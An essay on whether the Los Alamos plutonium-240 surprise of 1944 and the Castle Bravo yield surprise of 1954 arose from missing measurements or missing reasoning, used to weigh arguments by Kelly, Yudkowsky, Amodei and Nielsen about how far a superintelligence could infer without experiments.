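# Whether nuclear surprises came from missing data or from missing reasoning

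## The two surprises and the physics behind them

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the first American atomic bombs during the Second World War and the first American hydrogen bombs after it. Its physicists had two famous surprises. In the spring of 1944, they found that plutonium from a nuclear reactor splits by itself about five times as often as they had expected, and they had to give up the bomb they were building around it. On 1 March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands called Castle Bravo released at least twice the energy they had predicted.

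Both cases bear on how far reasoning can replace experiment. A better physicist might have predicted one or both surprises from what was then known, or the predictions might have required facts that nobody had yet measured. The question has become newly relevant because of worries about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system could design a weapon purely by calculation, controls on laboratories and test sites would do much less to restrain it.

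### Why reactor plutonium was a problem

The nucleus of an atom contains protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. The number after an isotope's name is its total count of protons and neutrons. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 both have 94 protons, and plutonium-240 has one more neutron. The two are nearly identical chemically, but their nuclei behave very differently.

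Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them and even slow ones can get in. Sometimes the nucleus keeps the neutron, which is called neutron capture. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Plutonium* (2014) explains how reactors make plutonium this way: uranium-238 captures a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which then emits two electrons, one after the other, to become plutonium-239. At other times the nucleus splits, which is called fission. This releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

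When plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it splits about 62 to 73 percent of the time and otherwise becomes plutonium-240. Any plutonium in a working reactor therefore accumulates some plutonium-240, with the amount increasing the longer it stays there.

Some heavy nuclei also split without being struck by anything, a process called spontaneous fission. Bernstein (2007), in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*, credits the explanation to the physicists Niels Bohr and John Wheeler. An energy barrier holds the nucleus together, but quantum mechanics gives the nucleus a very small chance of passing through the barrier even though it lacks the energy to go over it. This chance varies greatly by isotope: plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously tens of thousands of times more often than plutonium-239. Each fission releases neutrons, about 2.2 on average for uranium-238, according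 to *Spontaneous Fission* (1952), in which the physicist Emilio Segrè published part of the wartime work on the subject.

Those few neutrons matter because they can start the chain reaction too early. The parts of a fission bomb cannot sustain a growing chain reaction while they are apart, and the designers want the reaction to start when assembly is complete. If a stray neutron starts it while the parts are still coming together, the early burst of energy pushes the material apart before much of it has split. This is predetonation, and the resulting "fizzle" wastes most of the bomb's energy. A slow method of assembly gives stray neutrons more time to interfere, so it can tolerate fewer of them. In 1943 Los Alamos was planning to use a slow method, a gun that fires one piece of plutonium at another.

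At that point plutonium's spontaneous fission rate looked low enough for a gun. Segrè's group, then at Berkeley, had measured plutonium made in tiny amounts by firing particles at uranium in a cyclotron, and by June 1943 had found no more than five spontaneous fissions per kilogram each second. The group moved to Los Alamos and kept measuring. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the laboratory history *Critical Assembly* (Hoddeson and Westfall, 2010), describes three graduate students driving every day for eight months to a Forest Service log cabin full of electronics, 14 miles from the main site, to look for these rare events.

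On 5 April 1944 Segrè received the first sample of plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It contained more plutonium-240 than the cyclotron's product had, and its spontaneous fission rate was five times higher than the group expected, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), a Los Alamos review of the wartime measurements. The bomb would have to use reactor plutonium, because a cyclotron could never make enough. The much larger reactors being built at Hanford, Washington, would expose the plutonium to more neutrons and so raise its plutonium-240 content further.

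Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun. The uranium bomb kept the gun design and worked at Hiroshima, but plutonium required implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the metal, usually fast enough to finish before a stray neutron starts the chain reaction. Implosion was also far harder to get right. Morgan (2021) notes in *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* that the change forced a laboratory barely a year old to reorganize, and that scientists still doubted in 1945 that implosion would work.

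### Lithium, tritium and the Bravo test

Hydrogen bombs use fusion, the joining of light nuclei, as well as fission. The easiest nuclei to fuse are deuterium and tritium, heavy forms of hydrogen with one neutron and two neutrons. Deuterium is present in ordinary water. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so almost none exists in nature and it has to be made, usually by striking lithium with neutrons, a process called tritium breeding. Engineers who design fusion power stations plan to make tritium the same way, and much of the modern interest in these reactions comes from them.

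Lithium has two stable isotopes, and each has its own route to tritium. Forrest (2024), in slides on fusion measurements, writes them out much as follows:

- lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium
- lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

Helium-4 has four particles in its nucleus and tritium has three. Lithium-6 has six, so it must absorb the incoming neutron to split into those two nuclei. Lithium-7 already has seven, so it can split into the same two nuclei and leave a neutron over. That neutron is slower than the one that came in, but it can still make more tritium from lithium-6.

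The two routes differ more sharply in energy. The lithium-6 reaction releases about 5 MeV (million electronvolts, the usual unit for single nuclear reactions), and a neutron of any speed can trigger it. The lithium-7 reaction absorbs energy, so the incoming neutron must carry at least about 3 MeV.

Physicists express how likely a reaction is as a cross section, which treats the nucleus as a target of a certain area, measured in barns (b) or millibarns (mb, thousandths of a barn). A nucleus has a separate cross section for each reaction, and each one changes with the neutron's energy, sometimes enormously. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) gives the modern values. For the slowest neutrons, lithium-6 has a cross section of 938 b for making tritium, and lithium-7 has none. At 14 MeV, the energy of neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion,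 lithium-7's cross section is about 300 mb, roughly ten times that of lithium-6. Somebody who knew lithium only from experiments with slow neutrons would reasonably think of lithium-7 as inert. Lithium-7 also makes up more than 92 percent of natural lithium, and removing it is expensive.

The United States fired Bravo, which used lithium in its fuel, just before sunrise on an artificial islet at Bikini Atoll. It was a full-scale test, meaning the detonation of a complete device rather than a laboratory measurement of one quantity. Published accounts differ slightly on the yield the designers expected. *Castle Bravo*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives five to six megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified documents, gives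 six, and Los Alamos National Laboratory gives six to seven. The measured yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American nuclear explosion, so the prediction was too low by a factor of between two and three, depending on the account.

The designers had considered a yield of 15 megatons, though. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954 that gave an upper limit of about that size. The designers had worked it out at the request of the scientists running the test, as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The actual yield was therefore at the edge of their range, and it was a surprise because it was so far above the value they thought most probable.

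For decades, the standard explanation for the miscalculation has been that the designers counted on tritium from lithium-6 but neglected the effect of fast neutrons on lithium-7, which supplied a great deal of extra fuel. Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, found this explanation in both the laboratory's internal documents and popular histories. Based on new calculations, they say it is false. The question remains unsettled, and the National Security Archive says the reason for the miscalculation is still classified.

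### The fallout

Bravo exploded on a coral reef, carrying pulverized reef and radioactive debris into the stratosphere. Within hours, some of it fell on inhabited atolls to the east. A powder like snow began to fall on Rongelap about five hours after the detonation, and Brookings reports that some people played in it and ate it. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 people overexposed on the islands. The doses below are the whole-body estimates they cite, in roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure. The limit for task force personnel was 3.9 roentgens.

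| Place | People | Date of evacuation | Estimated dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 3 March | 130 |
| Ailinginae (a fishing party from Rongelap) | 18 | 3 March | 80 |
| Rongerik (US servicemen) | 28 | 2 March | 78 |
| Utirik | 154 | 4 March | 17 |
| Ailuk | about 400 | none | 13 |

The Rongelap people suffered nausea, skin burns, hair loss and falling blood counts. They could not go home until 1957. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American testing might account for as much as 55 percent of all cancers among the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and Ailinginae.

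A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was about 85 miles east of the explosion and outside the official danger area. Fallout contaminated all 23 of its crew, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Brookings gives the cause as acute radiation poisoning. American doctors at the time blamed infection from his many blood transfusions, a view Kunkle and Ristvet report with some sympathy, but he almost certainly would not have needed the transfusions without the fallout. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests. The outcry over the incident strengthened the campaign that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

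The mistaken yield prediction was only partly to blame. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if Bravo had performed as designed, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on yield. Their best evidence is Union, a later shot in the same series, which yielded 7 megatons and raised a cloud similar to Bravo's. The larger yield made things worse, but the decision to fire on a reef without first moving the islanders was a separate mistake that a perfect yield prediction would not by itself have corrected.

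### What it would mean to have foreseen them

Experts can fail to foresee something for several reasons, which are easily confused. One is missing data, meaning that even the best analysis of the existing data would not have been enough. Existing data are measurements that somebody had already made and that the experts could access on the date in question. This excludes results that came out later and results that were kept secret from them. Access matters a good deal because the field is so secretive.

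A surprise can also come from missing reasoning, when the existing data were enough but nobody drew the conclusion. The evening after Bravo is a small, clear example. A radiation gauge on Rongerik went off its scale that afternoon, and the news reached the command ship about an hour later. The staff there doubted the instrument, partly because a survey aircraft had reported nothing. They believed it had passed near the atoll, but it had changed its route and never went there. That evening, a second aircraft found contamination in the area. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by nine o'clock the command had enough information to deduce that Rongerik, and by inference Rongelap, would have to be evacuated. The decision on Rongelap came the following afternoon.

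A third kind of failure is missing attention. The relevant number is in a published table, but nobody looks it up because nobody suspects that it matters. This can look like bad reasoning, but it has a different remedy. Avoiding it requires no brilliance, only reading everything, which machines are well suited to do. If the nuclear surprises turned out to be failures of attention, even a fairly ordinary AI might have prevented them.

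The categories overlap when a measurement does not exist because nobody thought it worth making. This is missing data by the definition above, since no amount of analysis would produce the number. But a sharper analyst might have done better than the real physicists by seeing the gap and asking for the experiment, which would still have required a laboratory.

Existing data can also be wrong. Los Alamos physicists realized in 1944 that their own measurements contained mistakes, some very large. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* recounts that one of them, Robert Wilson, thought the state of the fission cross sections "a disgrace". Even flawless reasoning from a wrong number gives a wrong answer, and an analyst who has only existing data has limited means of telling which numbers are wrong.

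A person can foresee that an effect is possible without foreseeing how large it will be. Bernstein writes that high rates of spontaneous fission in plutonium were not unexpected, but that nobody expected reactor plutonium to contain so much plutonium-240. Some scientists on the project had warned about that isotope beforehand. Bates and Chadwick say that by 1954 physicists knew enough about the lithium-7 nucleus that tritium from it "should have been expected", but this claim doesn't address whether they could have predicted the cross section. The same surprise could therefore involve both a failure to reason that an effect was possible and a lack of data about its size.

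A designer's decision usually depends on the size of an effect. A gun-type bomb can tolerate some stray neutrons, so knowing that plutonium-240 might produce them does not tell anyone whether to abandon the design. Any complicated device has a long list of things that might go wrong, most of which turn out not to matter. The two surprises also had very different consequences, because the plutonium problem showed up in a small sample in a cabin, more than a year before there was a plutonium bomb to fail, whereas the Bravo problem showed up only in the explosion itself.

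Still, it can help to plan for a bare possibility. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific task group at Bravo, could not calculate the yield any better than the designers. In December 1953, while he was still pressing them for an official figure, he ordered that aircraft distances and other safety measures for personnel assume a yield above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths on the day of the test.

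## Three views: missing measurements, missing reasoning, or both

Writers on AI have argued for almost twenty years about how much a very intelligent machine could work out without experiments. Few of them discuss Los Alamos, but their positions imply different explanations of its two surprises. Some hold that knowledge of nature comes from measurement, so only new data could have warned the physicists. Others think people overlook most of what their data imply, and that a better analyst might therefore have foreseen both problems. A compromise view is that people can work out what might happen by reasoning, but have to measure how much of it will.

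### Measurement first

The technology writer Kevin Kelly called excessive faith in pure thought "thinkism". His essay *Thinkism* (2008), published on his blog The Technium, attacked the idea of the Singularity, in which an AI smarter than humans designs still smarter AIs and they quickly solve every technical problem. He quoted a scenario in which such an AI works out in a few hours how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the ingredients of a self-assembling nanomachine. Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work.

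According to Kelly, even a superintelligence that had read the entire scientific literature could not tell us how cells age, because scientists haven't done the experiments that would settle it. He also argues that no AI could review every fission experiment ever performed and come up with working fusion in a day, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he writes. He adds that simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to check it against the real system, which runs at its own speed.

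Kelly makes two claims, and the much safer one is that experiments take time. The graduate students at the log cabin near Los Alamos waited eight months for a handful of rare fissions, and greater intelligence would not have made the nuclei split sooner. But this only rules out instant results, and Kelly himself expects AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would. His bolder claim is that the answers are not in the existing literature. That is plausible for aging, but whether it holds for a particular nuclear quantity depends on what the literature contained.

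Progress on protein folding, the problem in the scenario Kelly mocked, does not fully support either side. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes that nobody has measured, which is the sort of thing his opponents hoped for. However, it learned to do so from a large library of shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades.

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal made a more technical case for measurement, arguing against a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that an ideally rational superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a candidate within three frames. He allowed that Newton's simpler theory might still rank higher.

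In reply, titotal grants that the earliest images would teach such a machine a great deal. It could rule out a huge number of possible worlds, and might infer that solid objects exist and move in three dimensions. Later frames would teach it less, since each looks much like the previous one. More footage would not help much either, because the gravity between two apples is far too weak to see. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes each apple several billion times harder. Even averaging over countless videos might fail, because neighboring apples disturb the air between them, which could push them together and look just like gravity.

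Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century. He needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance that twisted in response to tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out moving air. This illustrates titotal's main point, that an investigator has to isolate the quantity of interest deliberately. The webcam shows only that things accelerate downward, which they would also do if the camera were aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, so a machine's preference for simple theories gives little reason to choose it.

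The argument also applies quite well to the early plutonium measurements. Cyclotron plutonium contained much less plutonium-240 than reactor plutonium, so physicists could have learned little about that isotope from even a flawless analysis of its fission counts, and they needed a sample that contained more of it.

Still, the apple puzzle gives the reasoner less information than any real scientist has. The physicists of 1944 had years of measurements on other heavy nuclei and a working theory of fission. A modern AI would look up general relativity. The puzzle shows that some data are useless for some questions, however cleverly anyone analyzes them, but it doesn't show whether the data at Los Alamos were like that.

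### Reasoning first

Yudkowsky makes his claim about the apple partway through a short story, *That Alien Message*, which he interrupts to draw its moral. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, and over about seven weeks they transmit some 4.2 million bits, which form a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later, and more follow. People work out that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space and begin to infer its physics. The second picture shows that some of the objects move, and the third forces a major revision of the equations of motion. By the fifth, the new picture looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

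The alien senders turn out to be much slower and less intelligent than the humans studying them. Humanity eventually gets onto the aliens' internet, reads a few of their physics papers and learns more from the experiments than the aliens had. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently, and that a superintelligence would be to us what these humans are to the aliens.

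The story is good for his side, but the humans in it still need some data, though very little by our standards. A popular rival theory survives for ten years, until the second picture refutes it. The humans also rely on experiments the aliens have done, and they send orders to alien laboratories when they want to build something.

Yudkowsky accepts that inference has limits. One more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeating the same data adds nothing, and data carries no information about a quantity with which it is entirely uncorrelated. He thinks these limits are so far above human performance that they offer little reassurance. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every theory a computer could run and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It requires infinite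 computing power, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no real mind will come close to it.

The point about correlation matters a great deal for the nuclear cases because all nuclei consist of protons and neutrons under the same forces, so a measurement on one isotope is some evidence about its neighbors. Even without measurements on plutonium-240, there was some evidence about it from other nuclei. Judging how much that evidence was worth requires nuclear physics, and general arguments about intelligence can't settle it.

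In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky tries to quantify how much evidence a person needs to pick out a correct idea. The essay starts with Arthur Eddington's 1919 expeditions to test general relativity by observing a solar eclipse. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the results contradicted his theory, and he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this reply may have been reasonable, though it sounds unscientific.

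He measures evidence in bits. One bit is evidence that a true hypothesis is twice as likely to produce as a false one, and each further bit doubles the ratio again. Suppose that there are N possible hypotheses, all equally plausible at first, and only one is true. After b bits of evidence in favor of the true one, its probability is approximately 1 / (1 + N/2^b). With Yudkowsky's example of 100 million hypotheses, this gives:

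| Evidence for the true hypothesis | False hypotheses expected to pass the same test | Probability of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 98,000 | 0.001% |
| 20 bits | about 95 | 1% |
| 27 bits | 0.75 | 57% |
| 34 bits | 0.006 | 99.4% |

A test that only one false hypothesis in a million would pass provides 20 bits of evidence, which still leaves almost a hundred wrong answers along with the right one. It takes a total of 27 bits to make the right answer more likely than not, and seven more to make it nearly certain.

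So most of the evidence goes into finding the hypothesis, and comparatively little into confirming it. This is true of hunches too, since a brain without enough evidence can't reliably single out the right idea, even unconsciously. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence when he first wrote down the right equations, because it would be an odd coincidence if he had just enough to think of them but too little to trust them.

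In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky says that Einstein got this evidence from the other laws of physics. Einstein had almost no puzzling data about gravity except a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and as far as Yudkowsky knows, Einstein used that only as a check at the end. He had already built one theory on the principle that a person in a closed room cannot tell how fast the room is moving, and he extended this principle to acceleration. He also noticed that the mass that makes an object hard to push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which suggested that gravity and inertia are the same thing. He looked for the simplest law that fitted this pattern. In Yudkowsky's words, "he just used the data he already had, more effectively".

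The essay imagines another Earth where nobody does this. Physicists there spend decades adding corrections to Newton's theory as their clocks and telescopes improve, until someone notices that the corrections add up to one simple equation. They then insist that not even a perfect reasoner could have found the equation without all those measurements. Historians of the nuclear surprises could make the same mistake, concluding that the data were insufficient when the problem was only that nobody at the time saw how to use them.

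The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *Einstein's Arrogance* that most theorists believe in their own theories and most are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that he had chosen Einstein because Einstein had already succeeded once, and that having even a remote chance of being right takes a lot of evidence.

Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose that a thousand physicists each have 17 of the necessary 27 bits and guess the rest. Each has roughly one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly, so on average one will succeed and the other 999 will be forgotten. The one who succeeds has real evidence that narrows the possibilities enormously, but is still not entitled to any confidence. *Einstein's Speed* similarly concedes that history mostly records the names of those who reached the answer first, and that armchair reasoning has often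 lost. Yudkowsky's practical advice is to gather every scrap of evidence and to rely on high-minded thought only where experiments are too costly or dangerous, as nuclear explosions can be on both counts.

Einstein reasoned his way to the form of general relativity, but he did not derive the value of its constant for the strength of gravity, which had to come from measurements like Cavendish's. One commenter on the earlier essay argued that hardly any other equation is possible once a physicist decides to describe gravity as curved spacetime. Others disputed this, but even that commenter took the constant from measurement.

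### A division of labor

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days, because it would run into physical and practical limits. He finds it just as implausible that it would add very little. He borrows the economic idea of the marginal return to a factor of production, which is how much one more unit of it adds. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking in the same way how much extra intelligence would help with a particular task, and what else is in short supply.

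He also lists other scarce things, including data, the speed of the physical world, and the limits that laws and human institutions impose. Some systems are also chaotic, so tiny errors grow until prediction fails, and even great intelligence helps little. His view of data is similar to Kelly's. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

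Amodei's examples from biology support the missing-reasoning view instead. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, comes from an immune system in bacteria. Amodei says biologists had known of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could repurpose it. He thinks people could make hundreds of such discoveries if they made the right connections. He also notes that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.

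The CRISPR example is only partly a case of missing reasoning, though in hindsight it is easy to see only the step that required cleverness. Biologists noticed the strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but experiments did not show until 2007 that the repeats belong to an immune system. For much of those 25 years, biologists lacked a fact as well as an idea.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that it could do a century's work in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn things that "can't be deduced logically". He stresses that he means an AI that runs experiments, by controlling robots or instructing people, so his estimate is weak evidence about what an AI could learn from existing data alone. He expects intelligence to find ways around a shortage of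 data eventually, but through better experiments and instruments, which still require measurement.

Amodei doesn't discuss nuclear weapons in these terms, but his approach suggests that a good enough analyst could have foreseen both surprises in part. The analyst could have listed plutonium-240 and lithium-7 as possible sources of trouble, but would then have needed measurements to find out how much trouble they would cause. This difference between foreseeing a possibility and foreseeing its size resembles what happened with gravity.

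As a rule of thumb, theory supplies the possibilities and measurement supplies the numbers, but there are exceptions in both directions. Theory sometimes supplies a number. Anyone with a table of nuclear masses can use E = mc² to calculate the minimum energy a neutron needs to make tritium from lithium-7, without performing the reaction. The cross section is much harder to calculate from theory. Measurement sometimes supplies the possibility, when a new instrument reveals something nobody had thought to look for. Amodei himself quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that scientific progress depends on new techniques first and new ideas last.

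### Nielsen's use of Bravo

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) begins *Which Future?*, the text of a talk on the risks of superintelligence, with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. He gives the standard explanation, that the designers neglected lithium-7, and says that these very able people "failed to anticipate a deadly possibility latent in nature".

Nielsen wants his audience to wonder what else is latent in nature. He worries more about what a superintelligence would discover than about it escaping human control, the focus of most discussion. Its discoveries could include "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Humans found the threats we know about slowly, and a superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. He thinks making the AI obedient would not remove this danger, because it comes from what any deep understanding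 of the world makes possible.

Nielsen's account of Bravo fits more than one explanation of the surprise. If the possibility was latent in nature, perhaps only an experiment could reveal it, as Kelly would say. But saying that scientists failed to anticipate something usually implies that they could have, which suggests a lapse in reasoning. Nielsen also describes the error in two ways. He writes that the designers thought lithium-7 would be inert, which would mean that they missed the possibility altogether. In the next sentence he writes that it turned into tritium "far faster than expected", which would mean that they underestimated the effect.

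This ambiguity hardly weakens Nielsen's argument, since he expects a superintelligence to accelerate all of science, including experiments. It matters much more to the question of whether a superintelligence could do without experiments, because the two kinds of error suggest opposite answers.

The story itself is also in doubt, because Bates and Chadwick reject the standard explanation. Famous failures tend to acquire simple causes as people retell them, and Nielsen's talk contains an example. He said that square windows caused the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, but later added a correction after a reader told him that this is a myth that grew out of a misreading of the accident report.

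### Where the views disagree about the facts

General arguments about intelligence can't decide between these explanations, because each depends on facts about nuclear physics and its history. The explanations lead to different expectations on four questions:

| Question | Measurement first | Reasoning first | Division of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone foreseen the effects? | At most as a vague worry | Yes, or the clues were there to see | As possibilities, but not with reliable numbers |
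| Could theory have given the numbers? | No | Yes, closely enough to change decisions | Only roughly |
| Did existing data hold the answer? | No, someone had to make new measurements | Yes, perhaps scattered across work on other nuclei | They showed the possibility but not the size |
| Are the two cases typical? | Yes, nature often surprises theorists | Typical of people, but not of what the data allow | Typical where a decision depends on an unmeasured quantity |

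The two surprises may have different explanations. Predicting the one from plutonium-240 could have required a new measurement, while predicting the one from lithium-7 required only more attention, or the reverse.

Evidence of foresight is easy to overrate. Hanson's objection about lucky theorists applies equally to people who issue warnings. A scientist who warned about plutonium-240 deserves less credit if he also warned about twenty other problems that never occurred. A warning deserves more credit if the scientist gave a reason that turned out to be correct, and still more if he included a number.

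Whether theory could have given the numbers depends on how accurate they had to be. Physicists may know the relevant laws and still be unable to solve the equations for a nucleus of 240 particles, but a designer doesn't need an exact answer. An uncertainty of a factor of ten might not matter if even the lowest plausible fission rate for reactor plutonium was too high for a gun-type bomb. If the plausible range ran from harmless to ruinous, the calculation would be of little use except as a reason to measure the rate.

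Anyone who searches the old data today also has the large advantage of knowing which isotope to look up. A number that seems obvious in hindsight was once one of thousands. One remedy is a date-limited test, in which a person or an AI model has to predict a discovery using only material written before it. Even then, whoever sets the question can give the answer away by naming the isotope, so asking about the yield of a bomb is a fairer test than asking about lithium-7.

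Both camps have tended to argue from famous exceptions. Einstein's armchair reasoning is famous because it worked, and Bravo is famous because a prediction failed. Nielsen mentions a counterexample, also from weapons physics. In 1946, physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. Judging whether any of these cases is typical would require a much longer list of nuclear predictions, including routine ones that measurements roughly confirmed.

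## What was known about plutonium-240 before April 1944

Physicists had known about spontaneous fission for about four years when it ended work on the plutonium gun. Enrico Fermi suggested that it might happen, and in 1939 the Berkeley chemist Willard Libby looked for it without success. According to *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission*, a Los Alamos anniversary article, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak found it in natural uranium the following year. Libby's failure is easy to understand, because the process is so rare in uranium. *Spontaneous Fission in Separated Uranium Isotopes* (Chamberlain, Farwell and Segre, 1944) reports 24 fissions per hour in a gram of uranium-238. The same gram emits about 45 million alpha particles per hour, the helium nuclei its decay normally produces.

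The people working on plutonium took up the question of spontaneous fission early. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist whose Berkeley group discovered the element, moved to the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago in April 1942 to work out how to extract it from reactor fuel. Seaborg (1977), in *History of Met Lab Section C-I*, records that on his first working day he gave the fission theorist John Wheeler a report on a search for spontaneous fission in plutonium-238. People on the project already knew that a heavy nucleus might split on its own, but they didn't know which isotopes their reactors would make or how fast each one would split.

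### The warnings

The first serious alarm about stray neutrons in plutonium was about light-element impurities, not spontaneous fission. A gram of plutonium emits about two billion alpha particles per second, and when one hits a light element such as beryllium, it can knock out a neutron. On 14 November 1942 James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb project, heard that James Chadwick, the British discoverer of the neutron, thought impurities might make plutonium impractical for a bomb. According to Sorensen's *Thorium Research in the Manhattan Project Era* (2013), Seaborg had the same worry that month. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put the problem to a committee that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos. The committee concluded that chemists could solve it by making the plutonium purer.

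Purification was a reasonable answer to Chadwick, but it could not remove plutonium-240, which behaves chemically just like the plutonium the project wanted. Four months later, in a monthly report issued on 18 March 1943, Seaborg discussed the unwanted isotopes that a powerful reactor might produce, including plutonium-240. He wrote that an appreciable yield of it "seems rather remote". He added that capture would need to be only 1 percent as likely as fission to make enough of the isotope to matter. If it emitted alpha particles quickly, or decayed into element 95, it would complicate the purification. If it underwent spontaneous fission with a half-life of less than 10 billion years, that "might be serious".

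Seaborg's warning about plutonium-240 appears to be the earliest dated one. He named the isotope, explained how it would form and gave a threshold for concern. But he thought the problem unlikely and listed it with several others, most of them chemical.

Seaborg's later account is more flattering. In the journal entry for 17 July 1944, which Sorensen quotes, he recalls writing that spontaneous fission in this isotope "would seriously impinge upon our ability to use Pu-239 as intended". The entry omits his earlier view that the isotope was unlikely to form in quantity. Seaborg kept no diary during the war. He and his assistants composed the daily entries in the 1970s from reports, notebooks and notes of meetings, so they may reflect hindsight. The March 1943 entry closely follows a dated report, so it is much better evidence of what he believed at the time.

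Spontaneous fission also came up at Los Alamos's first conference, in April 1943, where Oppenheimer told the staff that no neutron could be allowed to start the chain reaction early. *The Conference*, a set of notes from the meeting, shows that he listed spontaneous fission and cosmic rays as possible sources of such neutrons. He also said that uranium-235 would support a chain reaction partly because there were "no known competing processes". Capture without fission is a competing process, so his remark suggests that physicists did not expect much of it in uranium-235, and they had no obvious reason to expect more in plutonium-239.

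In June, Los Alamos received a mistaken report from occupied Paris that Frédéric Joliot and Pierre Auger had observed spontaneous fission in polonium. If plutonium fissioned at the same rate, a plutonium bomb might have been impossible. The Los Alamos physicists suspected that impurities had misled the two men, but the laboratory's governing board agreed to give Emilio Segrè's group whatever it needed to continue its measurements. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history, the report also prompted work on more sensitive neutron counters. It therefore seems to have helped the experiments more than Seaborg's correct warning did.

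The anniversary article says that "several researchers" suggested that reactor plutonium might contain an isotope 240 prone to spontaneous fission. It doesn't name them, but Seaborg was clearly one. The official history describes a second route to the same idea, at Los Alamos. Physicists there were measuring how uranium-235 responds to slow neutrons, for a bomb design that they later dropped. They found resonances, particular energies at which a nucleus absorbs neutrons very readily. Theory implied that a nucleus with such resonances should often keep the neutron instead of splitting. If plutonium-239 did the same, reactors would turn a good deal of it into plutonium-240. The history doesn't say who made this inference or exactly when, but it places it before the reactor sample arrived.

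This is a good example of reasoning from data on one nucleus to the behavior of another, and it would support the view that the surprises came from missing reasoning. But the resonance measurements were new. An analyst with just the data of March 1943 could only have listed capture as a possibility, as Seaborg did.

On 25 November 1943, three weeks after the Oak Ridge reactor started up, Seaborg mentioned plutonium-240 to Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard doubted that it would be a problem. In Sorensen's retelling, Seaborg expected the isotope to fission readily because it has an even number of particles in its nucleus. If Seaborg made that argument at the time, and Sorensen didn't add it later, Seaborg had a physical reason for his fear as well as a list of possibilities.

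Seaborg also issued warnings that turned out to be wrong. In January 1944 he wrote a long memo arguing that Germany might soon build a bomb from uranium-233, an isotope made from thorium. Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab's parent project, passed the memo to Groves but saw no strong reason to believe its argument, and Germany had no such program. Seaborg's instincts alone were therefore not enough reason to accept his warning about plutonium-240.

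### What Segrè's group could see

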